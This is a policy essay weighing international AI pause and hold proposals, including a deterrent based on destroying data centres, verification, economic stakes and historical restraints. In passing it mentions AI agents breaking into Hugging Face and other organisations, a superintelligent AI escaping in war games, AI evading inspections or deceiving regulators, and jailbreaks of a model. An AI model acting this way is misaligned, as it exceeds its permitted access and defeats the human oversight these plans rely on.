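Near-human AI also makes a secret project easier to run. Such a project needs chips, electricity, ideas and people. The people are probably the hardest to hide, because others would notice if hundreds of leading scientists stopped publishing and moved to the same place. With AI that can do their jobs, the project wouldn't need to gather them. AI could also search for weaknesses in the inspection system, and Forethought proposes that AI models everywhere should refuse to help with this.

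Plan A would give secret projects some of their ideas, because it makes companies publish their research methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, estimates that about 38% of all progress in capability would leak to secret projects as a result, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy it considers.

Chips are the main obstacle. The same essay reports an estimate that a competent Chinese secret project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. In Plan A, that total grows about a hundredfold by 2033, so the same share would then equal half of all the computing power that existed when the deal began. To keep a hidden project as small as before, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.005% of the world's computing power. That would be very demanding, even though they could follow new chips from the factory, which is easier than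 hunting for old ones.

The AI Futures Project imagines China hiding a project under a hydroelectric power station and calculates that the project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that if a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, giant open data centres could do it in months, so the world without a deal would be even more dangerous. If progress instead needs enormous computing power, a small project poses little threat.

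He adds that Plan A lets the open projects advance fast enough to stay ahead of a hidden one, whereas under Plan S they would stop advancing and a hidden one would eventually pass them. That is a good argument for Plan A's first five years, but it no longer applies once capability stops rising in the mid-2030s, because the open projects will then have stopped too, at a level much closer to superintelligence. The essay on counterintuitive insights puts the risk at around 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the deal's members to act.

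### How Plan A's deterrent works

Plan A's answer is to let each country destroy the other's data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive. It would work roughly like this:

1. The United States and China declare where their AI chips are and let each other inspect the sites.
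2. They build new data centres where the rival can easily reach them. American ones go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada.
3. New chips run only while they keep receiving a code from the rival country.
4. Companies publish logs of their research as it happens, so that scientists, competitors and foreign governments can spot a forbidden project.
5. A government that sees one complains, bargains and threatens. If nothing else works, it stops sending the codes and moves to seize the data centres. Their owners can't defend them, so they wreck the machines before leaving.
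6. Both countries fall back on "cold storage", agreed stocks of chips in roughly the proportions they held before the deal.

The strange locations are meant to make the data centres easier to destroy. If the American ones were far from China, the two countries might fight over them, the Americans might successfully defend them, or China might decide that an attack wasn't worth attempting. In Mongolia, according to *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, the owners would probably destroy the machines themselves, without any bombing. The codes are an even less violent method, but governments may not trust a technical lock that someone could secretly bypass, so Kokotajlo recommends using both.

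Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a looser arrangement called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI. It relies on such projects being fairly easy to sabotage. Carlsmith thinks the arrangement looks dangerously unstable, since countries might learn to defend their projects. Plan A is meant to prevent this by having both sides agree to build data centres they can't defend.

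Destroying data centres might not be enough. Forethought points out that a country with chip factories and billions of robots could quickly build more, so the rival would also have to be able to destroy the factories and robots, which would make up most of the physical economy by the late 2030s.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The same essay's main objection is that the victim of a breakout would be ruining itself. Tom Davidson evidently wrote the essay. Kokotajlo's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, credits Davidson with both this objection and the essay's alternative plan, and Lawfare lists him among the critics Kokotajlo has had to answer.

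In the nuclear case, America refrains from attacking Russia because Russia would strike back. Davidson applies the same logic to data centres and finds that it works against Plan A. China would refrain from destroying America's data centres, even after America has cheated, because America would destroy China's in return. If China does nothing, both countries keep their economies, though China risks losing an AI race.

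How much of the economy runs on AI greatly affects whether a government would carry out a threat to destroy the machines. Suppose a government thinks extinction or conquest would be ten times as bad as losing its whole economy, and expects that destroying the machines would halve the risk. When the machines supply 2% of its economy, it should destroy them if it puts the risk above 0.4%. When they supply 80%, the risk has to be above 16%. A government that put the risk at 10%, about where some heads of AI companies put it, would carry out the threat when the machines supplied 2% of its economy but back down when they supplied 80%.

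The potential violator can do this calculation too. More useful AI gives it more to lose, but also makes the punishment less likely. Plan A's supporters can't count the larger loss as a reason for stability without discounting it for the lower chance of punishment.

The threat is also weaker against an American breakout than a Chinese one. By 2040 in Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. The cold-storage stocks would return them to 80% and 8%. If China punished an American breakout, it would go from having more than half as much computing power as America to having a tenth as much, whereas America would improve its relative position by punishing China. Kokotajlo thinks America is probably also the less likely of the two to want a deal.

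Kokotajlo accepts that carrying out the threat would cost a huge amount, and says the plan depends on this, because otherwise governments would destroy each other's data centres over disputes such as tariffs. He wants the threat to stop only those projects that frighten a major power more than an economic disaster would, and leaves everything else to ordinary diplomacy.

Kokotajlo also accepts that somebody might break the deal, betting that others won't enforce it. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he imagines a new president who is keen on AI, several years into the deal, when alignment research has made some real progress. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts but think it will probably be fine, so they are "too chicken" to act. Kokotajlo considers this much better than the present course, because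 the world would have had years to study the problem and someone would have acted if the danger had looked overwhelming.

That reply is only partly convincing. In the calculation above, the danger a government will tolerate rises from 0.4% to 16% as its economy comes to depend on AI, even if the danger has not fallen. A government's failure to act in 2038 would show that acting had become very expensive, but it would be only weak evidence that superintelligence had become safe.

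Governments might also disagree about whether anyone had broken the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, observes that radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it can. Detecting a dangerous turn in AI research would instead require agreement among experts, who are prone to disagree. The critic also fears that a country might wreck everyone's AI chips for reasons other than a violation. China could gain an advantage by doing so if its economy came to depend less on the chips than America's, and an unstable leader might do it for no good reason.

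This critic's larger complaint is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they get that far. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job in 2031. American regulators think it is too dangerous, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents shout and bargain until they agree to ban it. One of the AI Futures Project's authors replied that openness and the deterrent would improve on the present situation even without a formal procedure, and invited suggestions for a better procedure. Disputes like this should get harder to settle as AI becomes more useful, since more money will depend on each ruling.

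Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable, because nobody could lose their nerve, but it would also mean that nobody could stop an attack based on a false alarm. Governments would have to give AI systems the power to destroy most of their economies while still unsure whether they can trust AI, and it is hard to imagine a parliament voting for that.

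### Nvidia and the export controls

Forethought offers Nvidia's lobbying against American export controls on AI chips as a preview of the lobbying against such an attack. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, won important concessions, but Forethought overstates them by saying that the company got the controls removed. In July 2025, the government agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, three months after restricting them. In December, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the faster H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia's most advanced chips remained off limits.

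Nvidia's lobbying loosened the controls without ending them. Kokotajlo and Rodriguez still described them as in force in July 2026. The concessions had not brought Nvidia reliable sales either. Its August forecast assumed no revenue from Chinese data centres, according to HotHardware's "NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars" (August 2026).

Even the smaller claim supports Davidson's argument. One company, with less than half of its sales at stake, helped change a policy that officials had justified on national security grounds. An attack on the data centres would threaten almost every company in the country.

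But lobbying takes months, and a government facing a breakout might have only days to respond. Companies would do better to weaken the deterrent in advance. They could ask to build the next data centres at home to create jobs there, or ask for some chips to be exempt from the foreign codes because an outage would endanger hospitals. Each request would sound reasonable, but little of the deterrent might be left after ten years of them.

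Export controls have also made a deal harder to verify. Kokotajlo worries that, because of smuggling, even the Chinese government doesn't know where all of China's chips are. If both countries wanted a hold, China might be unable to prove it was complying, and America would suspect a secret project. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

### New leaders inherit old fears

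A hold that ran through the 2030s would probably outlast the leaders who negotiated it, in China as well as in America, since Xi Jinping would turn 87 in 2040. Carlsmith gives changes of leadership as one reason he doubts that countries could keep AI development stopped for several decades, even if they could stop it for a few years.

*Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* gives one Plan A author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening in its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year, or about 29% over the five-year hold. But the risk probably wouldn't stay constant. A leader who takes office in 2037 would have seen near-human AI make the country rich, might never have been frightened by it, and could offer voters more of it.

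Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he wants to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when two hostile governments stayed in constant contact and planned campaigns together. The comparison suggests that enemies can cooperate quickly and closely once they share a threat, but it is less encouraging about how long they will keep cooperating. The two countries were rivals again within a couple of years of victory, and a near-human hold that went well would make the threat seem further away every year.

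A domestic law might survive a change of leader better than an international deal would. An American president can in practice withdraw from most international agreements alone, but needs Congress to repeal a statute. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do. Voters and courts could then defend the American half of the hold, though China's half would have no equivalent protection.

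### Could shared benefits bind states to the hold?

Governments might keep a hold because they would lose valuable benefits by leaving. Under Plan A, countries other than America and China agree to follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth the AIs produce. These countries' share of computing power would rise from 12% before the deal to 45% in 2040. For a country like Mongolia, which has almost no AI industry, hosting American data centres could bring money, part-ownership and a say in how AI develops.

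Access to AI hosted abroad is a stronger inducement to keep a cap set near human capability than one set earlier. If a country's hospitals, tax office and factories all ran on that AI, losing access would be a catastrophe, so hardly any government would risk it. Under an early cap, losing access would be more of a nuisance, because freely downloadable models would soon catch up with the private ones and an expelled country could run those itself.

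The countries that would lose most from expulsion are the ones least able to break the limit on their own. America and China have their own chips, companies and data centres, and could still use Plan A's published research methods after leaving. Either could therefore keep most of its AI, unless its rival carried out the threat to destroy that AI.

The countries in between have more influence. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes machines essential to producing them. They could refuse to supply a country that broke the hold, which would hurt even America. But Taiwan might not be willing to refuse America, which it relies on for its defence. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these governments, along with South Korea, Japan and the European Union, would bargain hard over exemptions, access to technology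 and security guarantees. He thinks the plan's claim that the world would join with surprising ease simply assumes this conflict won't happen. These governments could demand more for joining as AI becomes more valuable.

Sharing the benefits would also create more countries that could break out. Davidson asks where Europe's data centres would go if it caught up with the leaders. If some were within reach of America and others within reach of China, neither country could stop a European breakout alone. America would have to trust China to destroy the data centres within China's reach, and China might prefer to join Europe instead.

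Much of this sharing would reduce America's lead. Its share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% to 35%, and its companies would have to publish their methods. Davidson thinks China could well end up dominant if the deal later collapsed, because it is stronger in manufacturing. An American president who shared that fear would have a reason to break the hold early, while America was still ahead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would want the deal either. China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, and may expect to win without one. Plan A answers that whichever country is falling behind will want a deal more. That is probably true, but it means one country would always be reluctant.

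Carlsmith describes another approach, proposed by Amodei in 2024, in which a coalition of democracies uses benefits and penalties to get other nations to follow its rules for AI. The coalition would keep its lead and so have more to offer, but the approach would also give China, outside the coalition, a strong reason to race.

### What governments did in 2026

In the early summer of 2026, the American government halted deployment of Claude Fable 5 soon after Anthropic launched it. Kokotajlo describes the measure as an export-control order and says officials feared that users could jailbreak the model, meaning trick it into ignoring its safety rules. The same administration had attacked the idea of licensing AI, and he takes the order as a sign that governments can reverse themselves quickly when something alarms them.

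The order rested on export-control law, which is a narrow basis for a hold. That law governs which foreign countries and people may receive a technology. It isn't designed to limit how capable a model an American company may train at home. The interruption was also brief. By 1 September Anthropic was releasing the next version, Fable 5.1. The government reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 as well, but a request has no legal force, and Kirgis and colleagues were already using that model in the experiments reported in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026).

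A government that can impose a stop by order can lift it just as easily. By mid-September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Amodei had called for a slower pace, Trump was saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, "Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs", September 2026). On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, "Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue", September 2026). Three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI.

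He made that promise on the day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's "Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar" (October 2026). Auditors and an official in charge could be useful in a future hold, but the accord's terms don't limit how capable AI may become.

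Other governments were not pressing for a limit either. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The British government's "Artificial intelligence update" of September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced AI, and a parliamentary committee called for one a week later.

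On 25 September, after Trump met Xi, the White House announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel doesn't commit either country to stopping anything, but it could help a hold last, because a government that saw a suspicious training run could ask about it before doing anything drastic.

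The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which players act as governments and companies on the verge of automating AI research. In quite a few of these games, Kokotajlo says, America and China have agreed to unplug their data centres, but usually after a superintelligent AI has escaped. Frightened governments may therefore be willing to give up far more than their statements in 2026 suggest. But the players had not spent years living on income from the data centres they unplugged, so real governments that had done so may be less willing.

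## Is an early cap easier to adopt and keep because less is at stake?

If years of income from AI would make governments reluctant to shut it down, they might do better to cap its capability before they depend on that income. The independent researcher Michael Dickens made this case in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* on 13 July 2026. He expects countries to struggle to agree on and enforce a limit at any level, but argues that both tasks get harder as AI approaches human level, by which he means doing most jobs at least as well as skilled people.

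### Why stopping might get harder

Dickens first argues that human-level AI would be so valuable that companies would lobby intensely against stopping, and everyone else would be tempted to carry on. The earlier calculations support him if actors would lose the same amount by breaking a hold at every capability level, but they support him less if actors who have more would lose more. He considers the temptation to go further but not what people would risk losing by doing so.

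He also expects near-human AI to make a hold harder to enforce. An AI that could speed up safety research would probably speed up capability research even more, because capability is easier to measure and AI tends to do best at tasks with measurable results. Recent models have improved more at maths and coding than at writing or philosophy. If one person in a garage with the latest model can do research that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors will find that research much harder to detect. But training a frontier model would still take a lot of chips, so that person is a serious threat only if AI also finds ways to train models with far less computing power.

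Some people want the most careful company to race ahead and then use its lead to work on safety at the last moment, when its AI can help most. Dickens points out that the company would face a certain loss if it stopped and only a possible one if it carried on, and he can't imagine its leaders judging the risk rationally. The LessWrong essay *Stop AI now* raises a similar worry, that the heads of AI companies don't seem to feel in control even today and may be unable to stop when it matters. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are some evidence against this, though they were brief.

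Finally, human-level AI would supply cheap, fast labour that its owners could copy as often as they liked. Dickens thinks this would change society so much that a plan to stop afterwards might no longer make sense. This is a better argument against agreeing late than against stopping late. Under Plan A, governments make their promise about five years before the hold begins, before human-level AI exists to tempt them. But they would have to keep that promise in an economy that had more than doubled since they signed.

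Dickens raises a doubt about his own case. The public already dislikes AI, and if AI starts taking people's jobs, their anger might do more to bring about a pause than the money at stake does to prevent one. So far the money has grown much faster than the anger. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic's value rose about 500-fold, while the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI barely changed. But AI hasn't caused mass unemployment yet, so his doubt remains untested.

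### Does stopping once make it easier to stop again?

Dickens was adding to a short argument by Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts. Grace was answering people who want to pause AI later. Many of them seem to assume that the world has a limited amount of "pausing credit", enough for a few months, which it shouldn't use yet. She thinks it is at least as likely that a pause now would make later ones easier.

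Grace's reasons are mostly practical. Stopping takes time, so people who wait for the last safe moment will overshoot it. A government that has paused AI once will have the machinery to do it again, and it would be reckless to try this for the first time when everything depends on it. She also thinks the public dislikes AI but feels powerless because people believe nothing can stop technological progress. She expects that more of them would join the effort to limit AI if they saw governments change the course of the technology.

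A company or country that pauses alone has limited pausing credit, because it can stop only for as long as its lead lasts. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Pause For Thought*, his survey of a 2023 debate about pausing AI. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could pause for just under two years, minus any months it had already paused. An international pause doesn't use up anyone's lead, so there is much less reason to save it for later.

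Grace's readers disagreed about how long stopping would take. The American order against Claude Fable 5 persuaded one that Washington could tell the big companies to stop, get perhaps 80% of the benefit, and settle the details later. Others replied that the order had halted deployment but not development, and that governments often schedule a measure to start two years after they finish negotiating it. These views are compatible, since one government can act overnight but a treaty takes years, so even people who would rather stop later have a reason to start building the inspection system now.

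Another reader questioned whether doing something once always makes it easier to repeat. Scientists learned a lot from Covid, but this reader had the impression that many people had turned against the restrictions and that opponents had used the years since to organise. The reply was that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, whereas a halt to AI research would hardly affect most people. That is probably true of an early cap that leaves existing systems running, but it would be less true of a hold imposed after people had begun to rely on each new model for better medical care.

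An early pause could also discredit later ones. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause might go wrong, because people may decide that a pause that came too early was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. One of Grace's readers added that if a country paused alone while the risk was low, China would catch up, and powerful companies would be right to say the pause had done little for safety. This reader thought an early pause was about as likely to reduce the chance of a later one as to increase it. A critic of Bostrom's list accepts that a pause in 2023 might have discredited later ones but doubts that one in 2026 would. The critic has a point, because AI agents had broken into several real organisations by the autumn of 2026, and the government could at least have used these break-ins to explain what it was worried about.

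Some opponents fear that an early cap would last too long. One of Grace's readers argued that an agency whose whole purpose is to prevent a technology never has a reason to allow it. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett also warned that campaigning for a generic pause could produce an indefinite one. This is a serious objection to adopting an early cap, but it also suggests that the cap could be easier to keep than its supporters fear. Officials who enforce a cap depend on it for their jobs and budgets, so they would defend it even if the public lost interest.

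### Is "train nothing new" an easier rule to keep?

The rule for an early cap could be as short as "nobody trains a more capable AI until there is broad agreement that it is safe." Plan A, by contrast, requires regulators to judge one new model after another using safety cases, a developer's documented arguments that a system won't cause unacceptable harm. One critic of the plan says nobody has worked out how to write regulations that reliably separate good safety cases from bad ones, and thinks Plan A makes sense only if government performs surprisingly well.

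The short rule also gives everyone the same obvious place to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who can't easily negotiate tend to settle on whatever option stands out. "Nothing beyond today's models" stands out in a way that "top human experts at almost all tasks" doesn't. If a company trained a much larger model, other countries would know it had broken the short rule, whereas under a rising ceiling the company could say it had only misjudged a test.

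One of Plan A's authors accepts that a halt (Plan S) would be simpler at first and harder to get wrong, because nobody could raise the ceiling too far by mistake. But if the halt is ever to end, regulators will have to make the same difficult judgements. The author puts the risk that the deal declines within five years at roughly 35–40%, and guesses it would be higher under Plan S, which would give up better AI that could help develop technology to stabilise the deal. The author isn't confident about this, since AI progress could also destabilise the deal.

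An estimate mentioned earlier put the risk at about 50% over ten years. If both figures are right, only about a fifth of the deals that survived their first five years would fail in the next five. Most of the danger would come early, while AI was worth less than it would be later, which is roughly the opposite of what Dickens would expect. Both numbers are guesses, but they show that someone can favour a late stop without ignoring the risk that deals weaken over time. A deal that has lasted five years might have better inspectors and more trust, and these could matter more than the growing temptation to break it.

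The short rule would also get more complicated over time. Governments would probably enforce it by limiting the computing power used to train a model. One participant in the 2023 debate assumed that the minimum resources needed to build a catastrophically dangerous AI fall by half an order of magnitude (roughly a factor of three) each year. At that rate, governments would have to lower the limit more than 300-fold over five years to maintain the same protection. They would also have to deal with developers who used less computing power more cleverly, a loophole that Nora Belrose predicted in the same debate.

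In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander took a forecast that put the arrival of transformative AI around 2040 and found that even drastic limits on computing power delayed it only to 2070. After that, ordinary computers would be good enough to train dangerous models. MIRI's proposal tries to avoid this by restricting research as well, but research is harder for inspectors to monitor than chips.

### Is a shutdown harder to sell than controlled scaling?

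People who favour controlled scaling, the approach behind Plan A, often assume that a global shutdown asks too much of politicians. In an online exchange, a defender of a shutdown disputed this, arguing that no government would leap straight to either policy. Governments would make the easy agreements first and build from there, the defender said, and by the time they had everything Plan A needs, a shutdown would take only two or three more steps. The defender also complained that critics compare a clumsy campaign for a shutdown with a skilful campaign for Plan A.

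A supporter of Plan A replied that a shutdown was probably a bit harder to achieve, but that even this wasn't obvious, because a shutdown would appeal more to people hostile to technology in general, while Plan A involves automating large parts of the economy. The supporter cared more about whether a deal would last for decades, because similar arrangements had often broken down in war games.

The votes against data centres described earlier suggest that many people might support a shutdown. But many of those voters might be disappointed by a hold that left existing AI in use and their local data centres open. If a campaign won their support by attacking AI as a whole, its coalition could want a deployment ban and see the hold as a betrayal.

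It is even easier to win support for a third option, a conditional pause. An anonymous researcher at a large AI company argued in the 2023 debate for a pause that would begin only when a model showed dangerous abilities in predefined tests. Almost everyone can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI, and companies don't have to give up anything they are already doing. The researcher expected political will to grow as evidence of danger became clearer.

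But the conditional pause is easy to accept mainly because it restricts companies only later, when they have much more to lose. Anthropic pledged a conditional pause and then dropped the pledge. A law would be harder to withdraw, but a conditional pause still shifts much of the difficulty from adopting a hold to keeping it.

### What would an early cap cost?

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, estimates what the world would give up by stopping early. It compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but can't replace them. In Agent World, AI agents can do people's jobs and do research on their own, and their numbers can eventually grow faster than spending on computers does.

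In Agent World, output depends on physical capital *K*, technology *A*, human workers *L* and AI agents *N*:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × [*A*(*L* + *ωN*)]^0.65

Here *ω* is the number of human workers one agent is worth, between one and ten. In Tool World, *N* is zero. If there were as many agents as workers and each was worth one person, the labour force would double and output would rise by 57%, even before the economy added capital. Agents also raise *A* by doing research, although in the model new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

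Nobody knows most of the model's input values, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The number of agents that a given amount of computing power supports varies by a factor of a thousand, and spending on computing hardware varies from 0.3% to 10% of output. On average, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%, compared with 1.8% for an economy with no AI.

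Growing 3.8 percentage points faster each year should make Agent World about 2.1 times as large as Tool World by 2045, because 20 years of growth at 5.8% multiplies an economy by 3.09 and 20 years at 2.0% multiplies it by 1.49. Sytsma instead concludes that Agent World would be about 3.6 times as large, and at one point rounds this to "nearly four times".

A few simulations probably grew explosively and pulled up the average. Suppose the gap is 2.4 points in nine runs and 16.4 points in a tenth, so that it still averages 3.8. Agent World then ends up about 1.6 times as large as Tool World in each of the nine runs and nearly 20 times as large in the tenth, so the average ratio is 3.4. In some of Sytsma's actual simulations, Agent World was several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World.

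A politician should therefore give more weight to the median gap, which was 2.6 points. Over 20 years, that gap would make Agent World's output about 65% larger than Tool World's. Giving up that extra output would still be a very large sacrifice, but a much smaller one than the headline figure implies.

Tool World is only 3% richer in 2045 than an economy with no AI, so going from tools to agents would multiply the benefits of AI roughly 20-fold in a typical run. That is twice the temptation that the earlier examples assumed for an early cap. But an early cap agreed in 2026 would allow more than Tool World does, because companies already sell agents that work for hours without help. Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe, that they can fully replace people and that the economy adapts to them smoothly, which all make Agent World look better. He presents the result as an upper bound on the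 economic gains from agents.

In most simulations, Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull clearly ahead, so voters might hardly notice the cost of a five-year early cap while it was in force, although the delay would make them poorer later. The gains are also small while agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but exceed 25 percentage points of growth a year by 2045 once agents make up more than 90%. This supports Dickens, because people would find it much easier to give up a boom that hadn't started than one that was under way.

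Sytsma also estimates that reaching self-replicating agents a year sooner would be worth about 60% of a year's output, which gives a rough idea of the cost of a year's delay. The estimates range from 20% to 380%. The method probably overstates the cost because it moves the whole economy forward by a year, and so counts ordinary growth as well as growth from agents. It would give a figure of almost 20% for an economy growing at 2% without any agents. The estimate also can't simply be multiplied for a longer delay, because five years would then seem to cost more than doing without agents until 2045.

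Sytsma finds that Tool World would be the better choice if its safety and other benefits were worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of output, with the highest figure applying to the least cautious decision-maker. By Sytsma's formula, even that person should reject agents if agents brought an immediate 10% chance of losing everything the economy would produce by 2045. Some heads of AI companies put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or higher, so by their own estimates an early cap would be worth the lost output.

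*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares a pause on AI today to a pause on electricity in 1880. On this view, stopping AI would cut off nearly all future growth, so the stakes are enormous however little AI earns now. That may be right about the lost growth, but the comparison also supports the political case for stopping early. Thomas Edison didn't open his first power station in New York until 1882, so hardly anyone in 1880 would have missed electricity. A pause then would have been far easier to maintain than one imposed after every house had electric light.

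### The six-month pause of 2023

Supporters of an early cap tried to get one in March 2023, while AI companies were still small. Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI developers to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't do so quickly. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

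No leading company announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so the company might have given up very little by pausing. In July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, and Anthropic released Claude 2. In October, the American government ordered companies to report their largest training runs, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety. Neither limited capability, and Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

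The companies had little to lose by later standards, but they didn't need to lobby against the letter. They could defeat it by carrying on as before, since compliance was voluntary. A low-stakes proposal can fail this way even if hardly anyone opposes it, because somebody still has to write a law and get it passed.

The letter also lacked committed supporters. When Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised the debate that autumn, many of the participants had signed it, but he couldn't find one who would argue for a six-month pause. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander says they had signed to show support for various other policies, and the letter was a compromise between them. Several participants preferred one of these:

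| Position | When to stop | When to resume | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | At once | After about six months | Too short to change much |
| Surgical pause | Just before AI becomes dangerous | Before rivals catch up | Nobody may recognise the right moment |
| Regulatory pause | At once | When a regulator can approve new models | AI might deceive the regulator |
| Total stop | At once | No fixed date | Better hardware eventually defeats it |

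Most participants thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so companies could have observed the pause without changing their plans. If the pause did delay them, the overhang might let them make up the lost progress in one jump. A company or country that ignored the pause would also gain on those that obeyed it. Some participants opposed any pause for these reasons, even though everyone in the debate thought AI could be dangerous.

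These objections are much weaker against an enforced hold that lasts several years and covers both America and China. Supporters of the letter hoped it would lead to something like that. *Is It Time for a Pause?* (2023) asks whether a small step would help people understand the problem and build towards a lasting solution, or mislead them about how much they would have to do. *We're not ready* supports a simultaneous worldwide pause but expresses less confidence that a partial one would help.

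Supporters of a new proposal in 2026 could point to real break-ins and draw on far more detailed enforcement plans, but they would also face companies worth trillions of dollars. They would need people who cared enough to keep pressing governments for years, and there is little sign that public unease has produced many. Campaigners who planned a march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July 2026, to demand that the companies commit to pausing if others did, expected a little over 110 people.

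## What happened to past restraints on profitable technologies?

Past cases give some support to Katja Grace's view that people can change the course of a technology. Her research group, AI Impacts, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where people could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others.

The table compares six restraints, ordered very roughly from the least to the most valuable activity. Recombinant DNA joins genes from different organisms. Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are gases that manufacturers once put in fridges and spray cans. OPEC is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries.

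| What people restrained | Value when the restraint began | Visibility of benefit and harm | Substitutes | Checks | How long it lasted, and what weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Almost no sales, but high hopes among scientists and drug companies | Both hypothetical | Other experiments and, later, artificial genes | Colleagues, then research funders | Seven months, then strict rules until the early 1980s; new evidence and commercial pressure |
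| Cloning babies or editing their germline, from 1997 | Very little, to some families and clinics | Benefit rare, harm easy to picture | Embryo screening, donated eggs and sperm | National laws, clinic licences, journals | Still in force in many countries; a Chinese scientist edited babies in 2018 |
| Commercial whaling, agreed in 1982 | Small and falling, to a few fleets and coastal towns | Benefit local, harm vivid on television | Mineral and vegetable oils, other meat | Catch reports, observers, campaigners | Still in force; Norway, Iceland and Japan have hunted outside it |
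| CFCs, 1987 | Essential to goods and services worth about $28 billion a year in America alone | Benefit familiar, harm invisible without instruments | Available within about ten years | Production reports, trade controls, air samples | Still in force; smuggling in the 1990s, illegal production in China after 2012 |
| Nuclear power in Germany, 2011 | About 22% of the country's electricity, to utilities, industry and households | Benefit rarely noticed, harm dramatic on television | Coal, gas, imports, wind and solar | Nobody can hide a power station | Permanent so far; a gas shortage delayed the last closures to 2023 |
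| Oil output above a quota, 1982 | Exports of roughly $200 billion a year, to OPEC governments | Benefit obvious to treasuries, harm a lower price for other members | Oil from outside OPEC | Members' reports and outside estimates | Still in force; frequent overproduction |

An activity's initial value is a poor predictor of how long people will restrain it. Oil producers have had quotas for 44 years, while biologists kept their full moratorium for only seven months. But how long a restraint lasts is also a poor measure of its strength, because many oil producers exceeded their quotas for much of that time.

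Six cases can't establish a rule, and these six are famous partly because somebody did hold back. Restraints that failed are easier to forget. One was an early limit on bombing from the air, which lapsed as the technology became more useful. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, when doing so had almost no military value. By 1907 airships and aeroplanes looked promising, and Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan didn't sign the renewal. Italy dropped bombs on Libya in 1911.

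### A pause before the profits arrived

In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to drugs or join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg's group feared that altered gut bacteria might escape and spread cancer or untreatable infections. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

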